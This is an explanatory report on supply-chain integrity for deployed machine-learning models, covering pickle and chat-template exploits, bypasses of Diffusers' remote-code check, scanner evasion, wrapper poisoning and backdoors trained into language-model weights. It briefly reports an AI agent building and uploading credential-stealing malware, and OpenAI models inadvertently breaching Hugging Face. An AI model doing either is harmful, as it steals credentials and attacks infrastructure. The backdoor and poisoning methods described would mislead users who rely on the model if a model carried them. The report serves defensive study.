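# Supply-chain integrity for machine learning: model tampering, silent updates and on-premise deployment

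## The parts of a deployed model and the path they travel

Supply-chain integrity for machine learning is the problem of verifying that the model running on a machine is the one its operator meant to run, and that nothing altered it on the way there or afterwards. A model reaches its users as a set of files plus the software that runs them, and several parties usually handle both. A developer trains the model, a public website hosts it, volunteers or companies repackage it, and an operator installs it. Each of them can change it, by accident or on purpose. Ordinary software has the same problem, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that model files are large, opaque and hard to inspect, which makes the problem worse.

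An engineering company that wants an assistant to answer staff questions about technical standards might start by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. The company then trains an adapter, a small add-on set of weights that changes the base model's behaviour, converts the result to a smaller format and serves it to staff from its own machine. *Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs* (2026) describes nearly this build, for river and sediment-control standards. Merging the adapter into the base model produced about 15.3 GB of files. Quantisation, which stores weights at lower numerical precision so that a model runs on cheaper hardware, cut that to about 4.7 GB in GGUF, a single-file format for quantised models. The built-in converter hung on Windows, so the builders had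 to trust one more download, a ready-made program from llama.cpp, an open-source project for running models on ordinary computers. Ollama, a program for running models locally, then served the file.

By this point the company depends on at least nine things:

- The weights of the base model.
- The configuration, which gives the model's architecture and sizes to the software that loads it.
- The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, the fragments a model processes. A changed tokenizer can alter how the system splits a dangerous string.
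- The chat template, a small script shipped with the model that formats every conversation before the model reads it.
- The adapter, which can change behaviour while the base weights stay exactly as they were.
- The loading library, which reads the files and builds the model in memory. Some model repositories also contain their own code, which the library runs if the user allows it.
- The inference server, which accepts requests and returns text (Ollama, in this case).
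- The system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. The river-standards build kept it in Ollama's settings file.
- The hardware, including its drivers and firmware.

A language model only continues a sequence of tokens, so a program called the chat template has to turn a conversation into such a sequence, with markers for who is speaking. Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates* gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which descend from the same base model but expect different markers. Using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, stress that templates are programs. Most use Jinja2, a templating language with conditions and loops, and the server runs them on every call. A GGUF file holds the template alongside the weights and tokenizer settings,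 so anyone who downloads one also gets a program.

Governments group these parts into broader categories. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published its guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025, then reissued it on 5 March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agencies name six components that vendors and service providers often have to source or manage: "AI training data, model, software, infrastructure, hardware, and third-party services". The New Zealand National Cyber Security Centre's landing page for the guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists five because it combines infrastructure and hardware. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's summary of changes (2026) lists the March additions, including sections on quarantining outside data and on testing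 whether a model performs as expected. The guidance is advisory, and the agencies let each organisation decide which measures come first.

The engineering company can place most of its nine dependencies under those six headings. The chat template is hard to place because it arrives with the model but runs as software. The company knows least about the training data, because it never received any. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face's download history in *Economies of Open Intelligence* and found that models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

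### Who can write to the files along the way

In their 2025 position paper *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues identify eight points between source and consumer where someone can interfere. An attacker can submit an unauthorised change to the source, break into the repository that holds it, get the developer to train from a modified copy, tamper with a dependency or compromise the training process. After training, the attacker can upload a modified model or compromise the hub. The last point is the consumer's use of a bad model. Researchers have studied poisoned training data extensively and the later points much less. Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that attackers have already exploited some of these risks, including the replacement of a model with malware.

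During training, the developer's staff can change the model directly, and anyone whose data or code is used in the run can change it indirectly.

Publishing a model puts its files on a model hub, a public site from which anyone can download models. Hugging Face, the main one, hosts more than two million. Each member of an organisation there has one of four roles, according to Hugging Face's *Access control in organizations*. Readers can only view repositories. Contributors can also change the repositories they created, members with the write role can change all of the organisation's repositories, and administrators rank above them. Paying customers can confine members to groups of repositories, but a member with the write role can still create, delete or rename anything in the group, according to Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups*. An attacker with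 one stolen login may therefore be able to replace a well-known model under its real name.

The hub's operator can change anything on the site, and an intruder may gain the same access. In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A break-in does not imply that a model was altered, but the risk of a compromised hub is no longer purely theoretical.

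Someone usually converts a model on its way from the hub to the operator. Developers tend to release full-precision weights, and community members make the quantised files that people install. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, across roughly 180,000 repositories. A few groups do much of the repackaging. Longpre and colleagues found that three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for more than 22% of downloads in the most recent year of their data, which end in August 2025. Whoever converts a model can rewrite every part of it, including the template and tokenizer. The engineering company converted its own model, so at this step it had to trust only its staff and the developers of the conversion program.

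A careful company then copies the result into a registry, an internal store of versions it has tested and approved, as the eight agencies recommend. The people who run the registry can write to it, as can any automated job with permission to publish there. *Sentry* (2025), which proposes checking model files as the machine loads them, treats the user's storage as a place where tampering can happen, along with the hub and the connections on either side of it. A check at download cannot catch later changes to the files on the company's disk.

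On the server, administrators can edit the system prompt, replace the adapter or point the service at a different file. In the river-standards build, a configuration setting selected the model, and questions went to the same address whichever model answered.

Operators seem to check little of this. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, examined 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as unsafe and found 3,757 (22.1%) still referenced in at least one open-source project. They then searched 1,156 Python files for recurring ways of using such models, and none of the patterns included a check on where the model came from. These findings are better evidence of habits than of harm, because a reference in source code does not prove that anyone runs the model. A search for common patterns would also miss a rare project that does check.

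### Integrity, authenticity and confidentiality

Integrity means that the files have not changed since some earlier moment. Authenticity means that they come from their stated source. Confidentiality means that nobody unauthorised has read them, which matters to a vendor protecting its weights and to a customer sending private prompts. Files can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a file from an impostor's account can arrive intact, and a thief can copy a vendor's weights without changing them.

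A file's integrity can be checked with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a common hash function, returns 64 characters whether the input is one word or a 15 GB model. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A company that records a model's hash on the day it approves the model can recompute the hash later and compare the two. The whole bundle needs one hash per component, and *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) describes deployments in this way, with one manifest of expected hashes and another of observed hashes. The check passes only if the manifests agree for every component, so it detects an edited system prompt as well as an edited weight file. But an attacker who can replace a file on a web page can often replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature addresses this problem. The publisher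 signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key approved exactly that hash.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners point out that signatures verify data only against its source and do not cover changes made before publication. Conversion opens a further gap, which Liu and Tsai (2026) measured in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. A developer's signature covers the full-precision weights, but the user runs a quantised file, usually from someone else. The converter could sign that file too, but a dishonest converter can produce an equally valid signature for a tampered file. To confirm that the quantised file came from the signed weights, somebody has to repeat the conversion and compare hashes.

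Liu and Tsai could assess 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories, and none had published enough information to reproduce its files. Honest conversions of the same model can differ. Quantisation groups weights into blocks and searches for a scaling factor for each block. Some compilers fuse a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds slightly differently. When two scaling factors are nearly tied, that difference can make the search pick the other one and write different bytes. GGUF has no field for recording such settings. But for four repositories that had published most of the information needed, Liu and Tsai supplied two missing facts, the compiler setting and the precision chosen for each part of the model, and reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on standard x86 processors.

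Signatures also depend on the assumption that attackers cannot break the underlying mathematics in practice. That assumption weakened in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say the findings do not apply to the newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. They have not published their methods. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who advises people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Most digital signatures use one or the other. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the US National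 Security Agency wants operators of national security systems to inventory their signatures and firmware checks, and warns that signatures built into firmware and hardware are especially hard to replace. A plain hash comparison uses neither RSA nor elliptic curves, but the operator still has to get the right hash by a route it can trust.

### Four kinds of deployment

How much an operator can verify depends on where the model runs and on its update channels, the routes by which new versions of the model or its surrounding software reach a running system.

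| Deployment | Where the weights sit | Who can change the model later | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted API | The vendor's servers | The vendor, at any time | The answers, and whatever the vendor discloses |
| On-device model updated by its vendor | The user's phone, laptop or other device | The vendor, through its update channel | The files, if the device gives access to them |
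| Connected local deployment | Hardware the customer controls, with a network connection | The customer's administrators, and outside parties whose updates the system fetches | All the files and their hashes |
| Air-gapped local deployment | Hardware the customer controls, with no connection to outside networks | The customer's administrators, and whoever carries in new files | All the files and their hashes |

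"On-premise" is another name for local deployment. The engineering company has a connected local deployment unless it disconnects the server from the network. Rented cloud machines fall between a hosted API and a connected local deployment, and which one they more closely resemble depends largely on who chooses the weight files.

A silent update changes a model in use without changing its name or telling the user. Hosted APIs are the most obvious place for this to happen, but it can also happen in a local system that downloads "the latest version" by name. Pinning prevents this by fixing the download to one exact version, identified by its hash, instead of a name that someone can point to a different version. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) notes that Hugging Face recommends pinning for models that need their own code to run. When the customer cannot see the files, the nearest substitute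 is attestation, which is a signed statement, often from the hardware, of which software and model a machine has loaded.

### Where an attacker can stand

The attacker with the least access is an outsider who uploads a lookalike model, named to resemble a popular one, and waits for someone to mistype or misread the name. The lookalike can contain malicious code or a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen input, the trigger, is present. Checking the signature against the real developer's key helps, but checking hashes doesn't if the victim takes them from the impostor's page. A dishonest repackager is harder to catch, because that person publishes under their own name and may have earned a following with untampered files.

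Someone who steals a publisher's account can upload a tampered model under the publisher's real name, without needing a lookalike. Pinning protects customers who fixed their version before the theft. A signature protects the rest if the publisher kept the signing key out of the thief's reach and the customers verify the signature.

An insider at the developer can alter the data, the training run or the finished weights before anyone signs the model. Every later signature check then passes, because the signed model is the altered one. *Sentry* assumes that the providers who sign models are secure, so it does not cover this attacker.

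The host may also be dishonest, whether it is a hub that stores files or a company that runs the model for others. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for recording a model's history, accounts for both malicious staff and outside intruders at such firms. In one example, a hub presents a model with a signature that belongs to a different model. A customer who downloads the files can detect the mismatch by verifying the signature locally, but one who only sends prompts to a hosted API has no file to verify.

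The vendor itself is the last position from which a model can be tampered with. *Atlas* counts producers among the possible adversaries, with motives such as evading regulation, planting exploitable vulnerabilities and stealing private information for profit. A signature check does not detect this tampering, because the vendor's signature on its own altered model is authentic. An air-gapped deployment prevents the vendor from making later changes but does not remove anything it built in before delivery.

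## Harmful code in the files around the weights

An attacker can harm a model's users through the other files in its bundle, without changing the weights. Some of these files are programs, and the loading software treats parts of others as instructions. When the engineering company's administrator tests a newly downloaded model on the company's server, any code in those files runs with the administrator's permissions. It can copy passwords and private documents, or stay on the server and alter what the assistant tells staff.

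### Pickle and safetensors

Pickle is Python's built-in method for saving an object to disk. PyTorch, a leading library for building neural networks, adopted it for model files, and much of the industry followed. A pickle file contains instructions that a small interpreter inside Python follows to rebuild the saved object. One kind of instruction looks up a Python function by name, and another calls that function with arguments from the file. An ordinary model file uses them to turn raw bytes back into tables of numbers. But the interpreter will call almost any function on the machine, including the one that passes commands to the operating system, so whoever writes the file can make the user's computer run commands while the model loads. The rest of the file can still produce a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

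Programmers have known about this danger for as long as they have used pickle. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) explain that people still use pickle because it saves complicated objects compactly and with little effort. They expect that replacing it everywhere would take a lot of time and coordination.

Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default used a restricted loader that refuses to call functions outside an approved list. This stops ordinary attacks, but Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, got malicious files past the loader by subverting an approved component. They believe they were the first to do so.

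The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing no instructions. A safetensors file begins with a short index that gives each table's name, number format, dimensions and position. The numbers fill the rest of the file. The format has no way to specify a function call, so, barring a bug in the loader, a tampered file can only produce wrong numbers or an error.

A safetensors file can still contain a backdoor in its weights, and the format does not establish who made the file. Converting an old pickle file to safetensors usually requires loading the pickle, so a company should do this on an isolated machine. A safetensors file also normally arrives in a repository with a configuration, a tokenizer, a chat template and sometimes Python code, and storing the weights in a safe format does not make these other files safer.

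### Python code that the user agrees to run

A model with an unusual design may need code that the loading library does not contain. Its developer can put Python files in the repository and add a configuration entry that points the library to them. Hugging Face's libraries do not run such files by default. Instead, the user gets an error message with a link to the code and instructions to set the trust_remote_code option to true if the code is acceptable.

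This leaves the review to the user, and some developers write programs that skip it. Nguyen and colleagues found open-source projects that name a model already flagged as unsafe and set trust_remote_code to true in the same call. They give examples but no count, so it is unclear how common this is. Even a developer who reads the code has approved only that version. Unless the program pins that version, the program will run whatever code the publisher puts there next.

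### How the Diffusers check failed

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, with about seven million downloads a month. It had the same safeguard, and in 2026 researchers found several ways around it. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, describe how the library loaded a model before version 0.38.0:

1. It requested the configuration file from the hub.
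2. It checked whether the model needed custom code. If so, and the user had not set trust_remote_code, it stopped.
3. It requested the rest of the repository.
4. It read the configuration again, this time from the downloaded copy, and ran any custom code that the configuration pointed to.

The check in step 2 applied only to the configuration from step 1. Unless the user had pinned a version, each request fetched the newest version at that moment. A publisher who changed the repository between the two requests could pass the check with a harmless configuration and then deliver one that loaded malicious code. In local tests by Zaban and Shani of the security company Zafran, the gap lasted about 0.3 seconds.

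An attacker could hardly hit a particular customer in that gap, but could repeatedly change a popular repository and change it back. If a model got 10,000 first-time downloads a day, or one every 8.6 seconds, each malicious change would have about a 3.5% chance of landing in some customer's gap, so the attacker would need roughly 29 tries per victim. With 100 downloads a day, it would take about 2,900. Customers who already had all the files on disk were safe, because the library skipped step 3. OSV's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026), the public record of this flaw, gives it a severity of 7.5 out of 10.

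The other flaws did not depend on timing and scored 8.8. One came from a text-handling error in the library. If the user had not asked for custom code, the relevant setting held Python's empty value, None. The loader in step 4 turned this value into a file name and ran that file if the repository contained it. The check in step 2 did not look for it. The file could also return a normal image generator, so the user would see no sign of trouble.

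A GitHub user called Vancir reported three more variants. In one, the model and its custom code came from different repositories, and the library looked for the code in the wrong one, found nothing and let the load continue. The other two affected models loaded from a local folder. The check was part of the download function, so the library never ran it when there was no download. A company that copied models into its own registry therefore got less protection from the check than one that downloaded them each time.

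Zaban and Shani reported their findings on 19 March 2026, and Hugging Face released version 0.38.0 on 30 April. The new version runs its check when the library imports custom code, however the code arrived. According to The Hacker News (2026), the maintainers recommend that users who cannot upgrade search their local copies for unexpected Python files. Pinning a version also closes the 0.3-second gap, because both requests then fetch the same files.

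Transformers, Hugging Face's library for text models, had a related weakness that affected users who had already set trust_remote_code. In some cases it looked up the newest version twice before fetching the code, so a publisher could swap the code between the two lookups. The library printed a warning about the new files and ran them anyway. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the flaw.

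### Chat templates that rewrite the prompt

A chat template goes through the conversation message by message, then adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn so that the model continues with its answer. Its conditional statements can also add text that nobody typed, such as default instructions when the operator has supplied none, or a description of the available tools.

A dishonest repackager can use the same features to change the prompt. For example, an extra condition in the template could add a sentence to the operator's instructions whenever a certain product name comes up. The user's input is normal, the operator's saved system prompt is unchanged, and the weights match the original. An operator can check for this by comparing the template with the original developer's, or by logging the exact text the server passes to the model.

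A malicious template can also attack the server directly. Jinja templates can access objects in the Python program that renders them, and may be able to use those objects to run commands. Transformers renders templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to prevent this, but some inference servers use Jinja without a sandbox.

The intruders who broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 exploited a similar confusion between settings and code. They got in through a malicious dataset, and Elastic, a security software company, says the entry point was the dataset's configuration. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had modified its public models, according to Zaban and Shani.

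### Wrappers that change the answer

A wrapper is the code that prepares a prompt for the model and tidies up its answer, usually with settings from a separate configuration file. A reviewer who reads each file alone may find nothing wrong even if the two are harmful together. In August 2026, Arif, Lou and Zheng tested this idea in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* with a wrapper that altered the model's answers only if two conditions held.

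For the first condition, they hid a short piece of text in the wrapper and stored its keyed hash, a fingerprint that only someone with a secret key can compute, in the configuration file. When the application ran, the wrapper recomputed the keyed hash from the hidden text and compared it with the stored value. For the second condition, an ordinary hash of the wrapper, ignoring comments and spacing, had to match another stored value. If both checks passed, the wrapper changed the answer after the model had written it. Otherwise it left the answer unchanged. Editing the wrapper's logic therefore switched off the hidden behaviour, and anyone who copied the files without the key could not use it.

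Arif and colleagues tested this on fifteen language and vision-language models, and the conditions worked as designed in all 75 configurations. For the five models in their main test, the altered output appeared in 91% to 100% of cases. They chose harmless changes. Adding a banner or a disclaimer always worked, while reordering recommendations worked 17% of the time, because many answers contained no list to reorder. Accuracy on six standard tasks changed by less than two percentage points, so an operator who only ran benchmarks would probably miss the tampering. Latency rose by less than 0.5%.

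Arif and colleagues then added defences, including a scanner for wrapper code and a filter for suspicious text, but the altered output still appeared in 68% to 82% of cases. When they signed only the weights and software packages, it appeared in 75% to 82%. Such a signature does not cover the wrapper, so even that drop is hard to explain. They attribute results below 100% to how answers were displayed, parsed and filtered. Signing the whole bundle, including the wrapper and configuration, blocked the attack entirely.

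The success rates matter less than they may seem to, because the attack never interacts with the model. Its code edits finished answers, so it will work with nearly any model, including one behind a vendor's API. The secret key is a bigger obstacle for the attacker, because it has to be on the victim's machine when the application runs. An attacker who can only publish files has no obvious way to put it there, but a contractor who supplies the files and also configures the server does.

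Tampered libraries can have the same effect. A diffusion image generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step, and under common settings the noise and the prompt together fully determine the picture. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the function that supplies the noise, as a malicious software package could. When the attackers had anticipated the prompt, three versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, reproduced the chosen picture exactly in 100 trials, with unmodified weights. With prompts they had not anticipated, the attack had much weaker control, and the results scored 0.22 to 0.28 for similarity to the target, where 1 means identical and unrelated pictures scored 0.07 to 0.11. The paper proposes a hardware source of quantum randomness as a defence. Checking the installed libraries against hashes from their real publishers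 would be cheaper, and should catch a tampered package before it runs.

### Two campaigns in 2026

On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, that impersonated an OpenAI model. OpenAI had released the real Privacy Filter in April to find and redact personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). The fake repository copied the real model's description almost word for word (HiddenLayer, 2026, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*). The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

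The script began with decoy code that imitated a model loader. A function whose name suggested an integrity check then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, the command set off several more downloads, ending with a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS it failed silently.

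Disabling trust_remote_code or using a safer weight format would not have helped, because the victims ran the script themselves. Pinning the repository would not have helped much, because the command was on another site, where the attacker could replace it without changing any file on Hugging Face.

The fake Privacy Filter repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. HiddenLayer does not estimate the number of victims, and the download count is a poor guide to it. Another account uploaded six repositories on 24 April that had names resembling popular models and contained nearly the same script. Hugging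 Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

In a November campaign, an AI agent used a new account to upload what looked like a tuned version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings that JFrog, a software security company, published on 24 November. The files contained code for stealing credentials, which could start through either of two pickle files, or through custom Python if the user had set trust_remote_code. The chat template was also written to break out of its sandbox. PyTorch's restricted loader blocks those pickle files, and the sandbox in transformers blocks that template.

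Once running, the code collected passwords and access tokens from the server and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A company's network may well allow this traffic, since its servers already fetch models from Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup recommends letting those servers download from the site but not upload to it.

Fourteen seconds after the first upload, the agent's own test run triggered the code and published the agent's keys. The leaked data identified the agent as ARTEX, which is built for offensive hacking and was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog does not know who was directing it. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model that had no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it because there was no pickle file to scan. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

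### What scanners catch

Hugging Face runs five scanners on uploaded models, according to Pradhan and colleagues. PickleScan, Guardian and JFrog's scanner look for unsafe model files, while ClamAV and VirusTotal look for malware in general. Most model scanners list the functions that a pickle file would call, without running the file, and compare them with a denylist of dangerous functions, an allowlist of harmless ones, or both.

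A denylist misses any dangerous function that nobody has thought to include, and Python's libraries contain many functions that can run a command indirectly. An allowlist raises a false alarm whenever a harmless model uses a function that isn't listed. Dynamic scanners load the file in an isolated environment and record what it does, but this takes more computing power.

Liu and colleagues tested four scanners, including two that Hugging Face uses. They found 22 ways that five popular frameworks load pickles, often from inside an archive or a compressed file, and tested each with an undisguised malicious pickle. All four scanners missed the pickle in 19 cases. They also found nine kinds of malformed file that could crash a scanner partway through, seven of which worked against all four. They then collected 133 functions that an attacker could use in place of the well-known dangerous ones.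 The best scanner, Protect AI's, missed 89% of these, and the others missed 98% to 100%. An automated system built around DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model, produced working test files for 104 of the 133 functions, so finding new ones no longer takes much expert time.

Several developers then closed some of the gaps. Protect AI updated its scanner and paid the researchers $12,000, and the makers of Keras, a neural-network library, blocked one loading route. NVIDIA postponed one fix because it would have made the software unusable. By July 2026, six of the eight scanners that Pradhan and colleagues tried caught a sample based on this work, but the group's newest method evaded detection 63% of the time in a test of ten scanners. Scanners seem to catch up with each published method and then miss the next one, so a clean scan is weak evidence that a capable attacker hasn't tampered with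 a file.

There is less data on false alarms. Liu and colleagues examined the 100 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 6 December 2025 and found no sign of the evasion methods they had discovered. Hugging Face's scanner wrongly marked one of the models as unsafe. Four others, all harmless, used functions on neither of its lists, so the scanner left the decision to the user. A stricter scanner that rejected every unlisted function would have blocked all five. Liu and colleagues worry that people who see many warnings about harmless models will stop reading them.

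*Detecting AI Pickling* (Nice, 2026), a study for the security training organisation SANS Institute, compared four tools for inspecting models. Some flagged too many harmless models, while others missed poisoned files in certain formats. Nice concludes that companies should not approve or reject models based on a single tool.

*SafePickle* (2026) replaces the fixed lists with a machine-learning classifier and compares it with PickleBall, an earlier defence that writes a separate policy for each library. On a dataset built for PickleBall, the classifier had an F1 score of 81%, against 76% for PickleBall. The F1 score combines the share of malicious files caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The classifier also caught all nine of the evasive samples it was given from Liu and colleagues' work, but that is a small sample, and none of the files had been designed to fool this classifier.

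Companies can also limit what malicious code can do once it runs. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, Jeremy Powell, security chief at the software company Sumo Logic, recommends restricting outgoing connections, dividing networks into separate parts and handling credentials carefully. These measures work even when a scanner has missed the file. If the engineering company tests new models on a machine with no passwords and no internet access, a credential stealer will find little to take and won't be able to send it out.

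### How far unsafe files spread

A warning on a model's page does not reach everyone who depends on the model. In their October 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues found 21,313 references to the flagged models in 5,040 GitHub repositories. Some of these repositories also published software packages, 185 in total. Most were container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Flagged models also appeared in 1,239 Spaces, the web applications that Hugging Face hosts.

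These counts overstate the danger somewhat. The model with the most references is one of Hugging Face's own test models, which developers mainly use in automated checks. Scanners also flag harmless files.

Fine-tuning spreads the files further. Developers had used 136 of the flagged models as the base for 419 new ones, and scanners had flagged 43 of those as well. One sentiment classifier, flagged because its pickle file could run code on loading, had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces. Only four of the 24 models built on it had switched to safetensors, and nobody had scanned most of the 24.

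## Altered weights

An attacker who changes only the numbers in a weight file leaves no code for a scanner to find. The file loads normally, even in the safetensors format, and the model can still answer most questions as before. A skilled analyst can work out what an ordinary program does from the finished file, but *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from the code-security company Semgrep, points out that nobody can yet do this for a model. Semgrep knows of no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. Most of the evidence on altered weights therefore comes from researchers who attacked their own models.

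Researchers have altered model weights by training on bad examples, calculating a change to a single matrix, exploiting the rounding in quantisation and flipping bits in the memory of a running machine.

### Poisoned training examples

Training adjusts a model's weights to make the text in its training examples more probable. Fine-tuning continues this on a smaller set of examples. Anyone who can download an open-weight model can fine-tune it on examples that contain a flaw and publish the result. To hide the flaw, the attacker includes some examples where the prompt contains a trigger and the answer is bad, and others where the prompt has no trigger and the answer is normal. The model then learns to give the bad answer only when the trigger is present.

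Katie Paxton-Fear, who lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model in July 2026. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, which draws on reporting by The Register, Paxton-Fear first trained a model to swap one JavaScript coding convention for another, even when prompted not to. Paxton-Fear then added a backdoor. After ten poisoned examples, the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets outsiders run commands on the machine. The work cost under $100 and took about an hour, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. Ten examples may be enough because the model can already write both safe and unsafe code, so the training only has to change which one it tends to write.

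An attacker can tamper with a model without writing bad answers to train it on. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, a coding model trained to act as if its system prompt contained an extra, malicious instruction. It learned to process the normal system prompt the way the original model processed the altered one. The training left most of the weights unchanged and took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). BadSeek has the same architecture, number of parameters and inference code as the original, so a user who compares only those will see no difference. Comparing its hash with that of the original developer's file would reveal the change, but this would not help a customer who expected a fine-tuned model, whose hash would differ anyway.

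Fine-tuning data can also be poisoned indirectly, because companies often train a small model on records of a larger model's work. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which an attacker tampered with the larger model's inputs while it produced those records. The small model trained on them learned to leak data.

An attacker may be able to tamper with a language model without access to it, because developers pretrain these models (train them from scratch) mostly on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, the largest models were the safest, because they train on so much text that an attacker would have to supply a huge amount to reach 0.1%.

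In October 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data of each. A poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a made-up trigger word, then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

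Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by its perplexity. A perplexity of 50 means the text is about as hard to predict as a series of choices among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. At every model size, the rise was over 200 by the end of training with 250 poisoned documents, and the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. The share was about 22 times higher for the smallest model, at 0.0035%, yet the attack worked about as well on both. Larger models learn more from each example, which Souly and colleagues think may offset the dilution. Ordinary documents also never contain the trigger, which probably helps the attacker because adding clean text doesn't train the model to respond to it differently.

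The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. The result also held for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service without access to the weights.

Anthropic warns against generalising too far from these results, because gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and earlier work found it harder to make a model write vulnerable code or drop its safety training. Nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. Anthropic also argues that the attacker's main problem is getting any chosen text into the training set, rather than the number of documents, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page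 could simply make it longer. Getting text in may be easier than this suggests, however. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of a typical training set. That 0.27% is more than a thousand times the share that was enough to poison the 13-billion-parameter model.

### Editing one fact

Someone who wants to change a single fact can calculate the change directly. Parts of a language model work somewhat like a lookup table. A matrix of weights, W, multiplies a list of numbers, k, that represents a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, and the product Wk represents something the model associates with it, such as Paris. To make the model return a different list, v, for the same subject, the attacker replaces W with W':

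W' = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The term v − Wk is the gap between the answer the attacker wants and the model's current answer. Multiplying it by kᵀ, which is k written as a row, produces a matrix that adds this gap to the output in proportion to how strongly an input resembles k. Dividing by kᵀk, the squared length of k, scales the correction so that k itself receives the full gap, and the edited matrix W' gives W'k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v. This is called a rank-one change because every row of the added matrix is a multiple of kᵀ.

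A two-dimensional example shows how selective the edit is. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, and let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Then v − Wk = (−1, 1) and kᵀk = 1, so the added matrix has the rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the new matrix W' has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). W' turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), as the attacker intended, and leaves (0, 1) unchanged. But it also changes inputs that partly overlap with k. For example, it turns (1, 1) into (0, 2).

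In a real model these lists have thousands of entries, and two unrelated subjects usually overlap only a little. Related subjects overlap more, so an edit to one can affect the others. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), who developed the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, reduce this effect with a correction based on the inputs the matrix normally receives. The attacker needs the weights and has to find the right layer, k and v, but does not need a training set.

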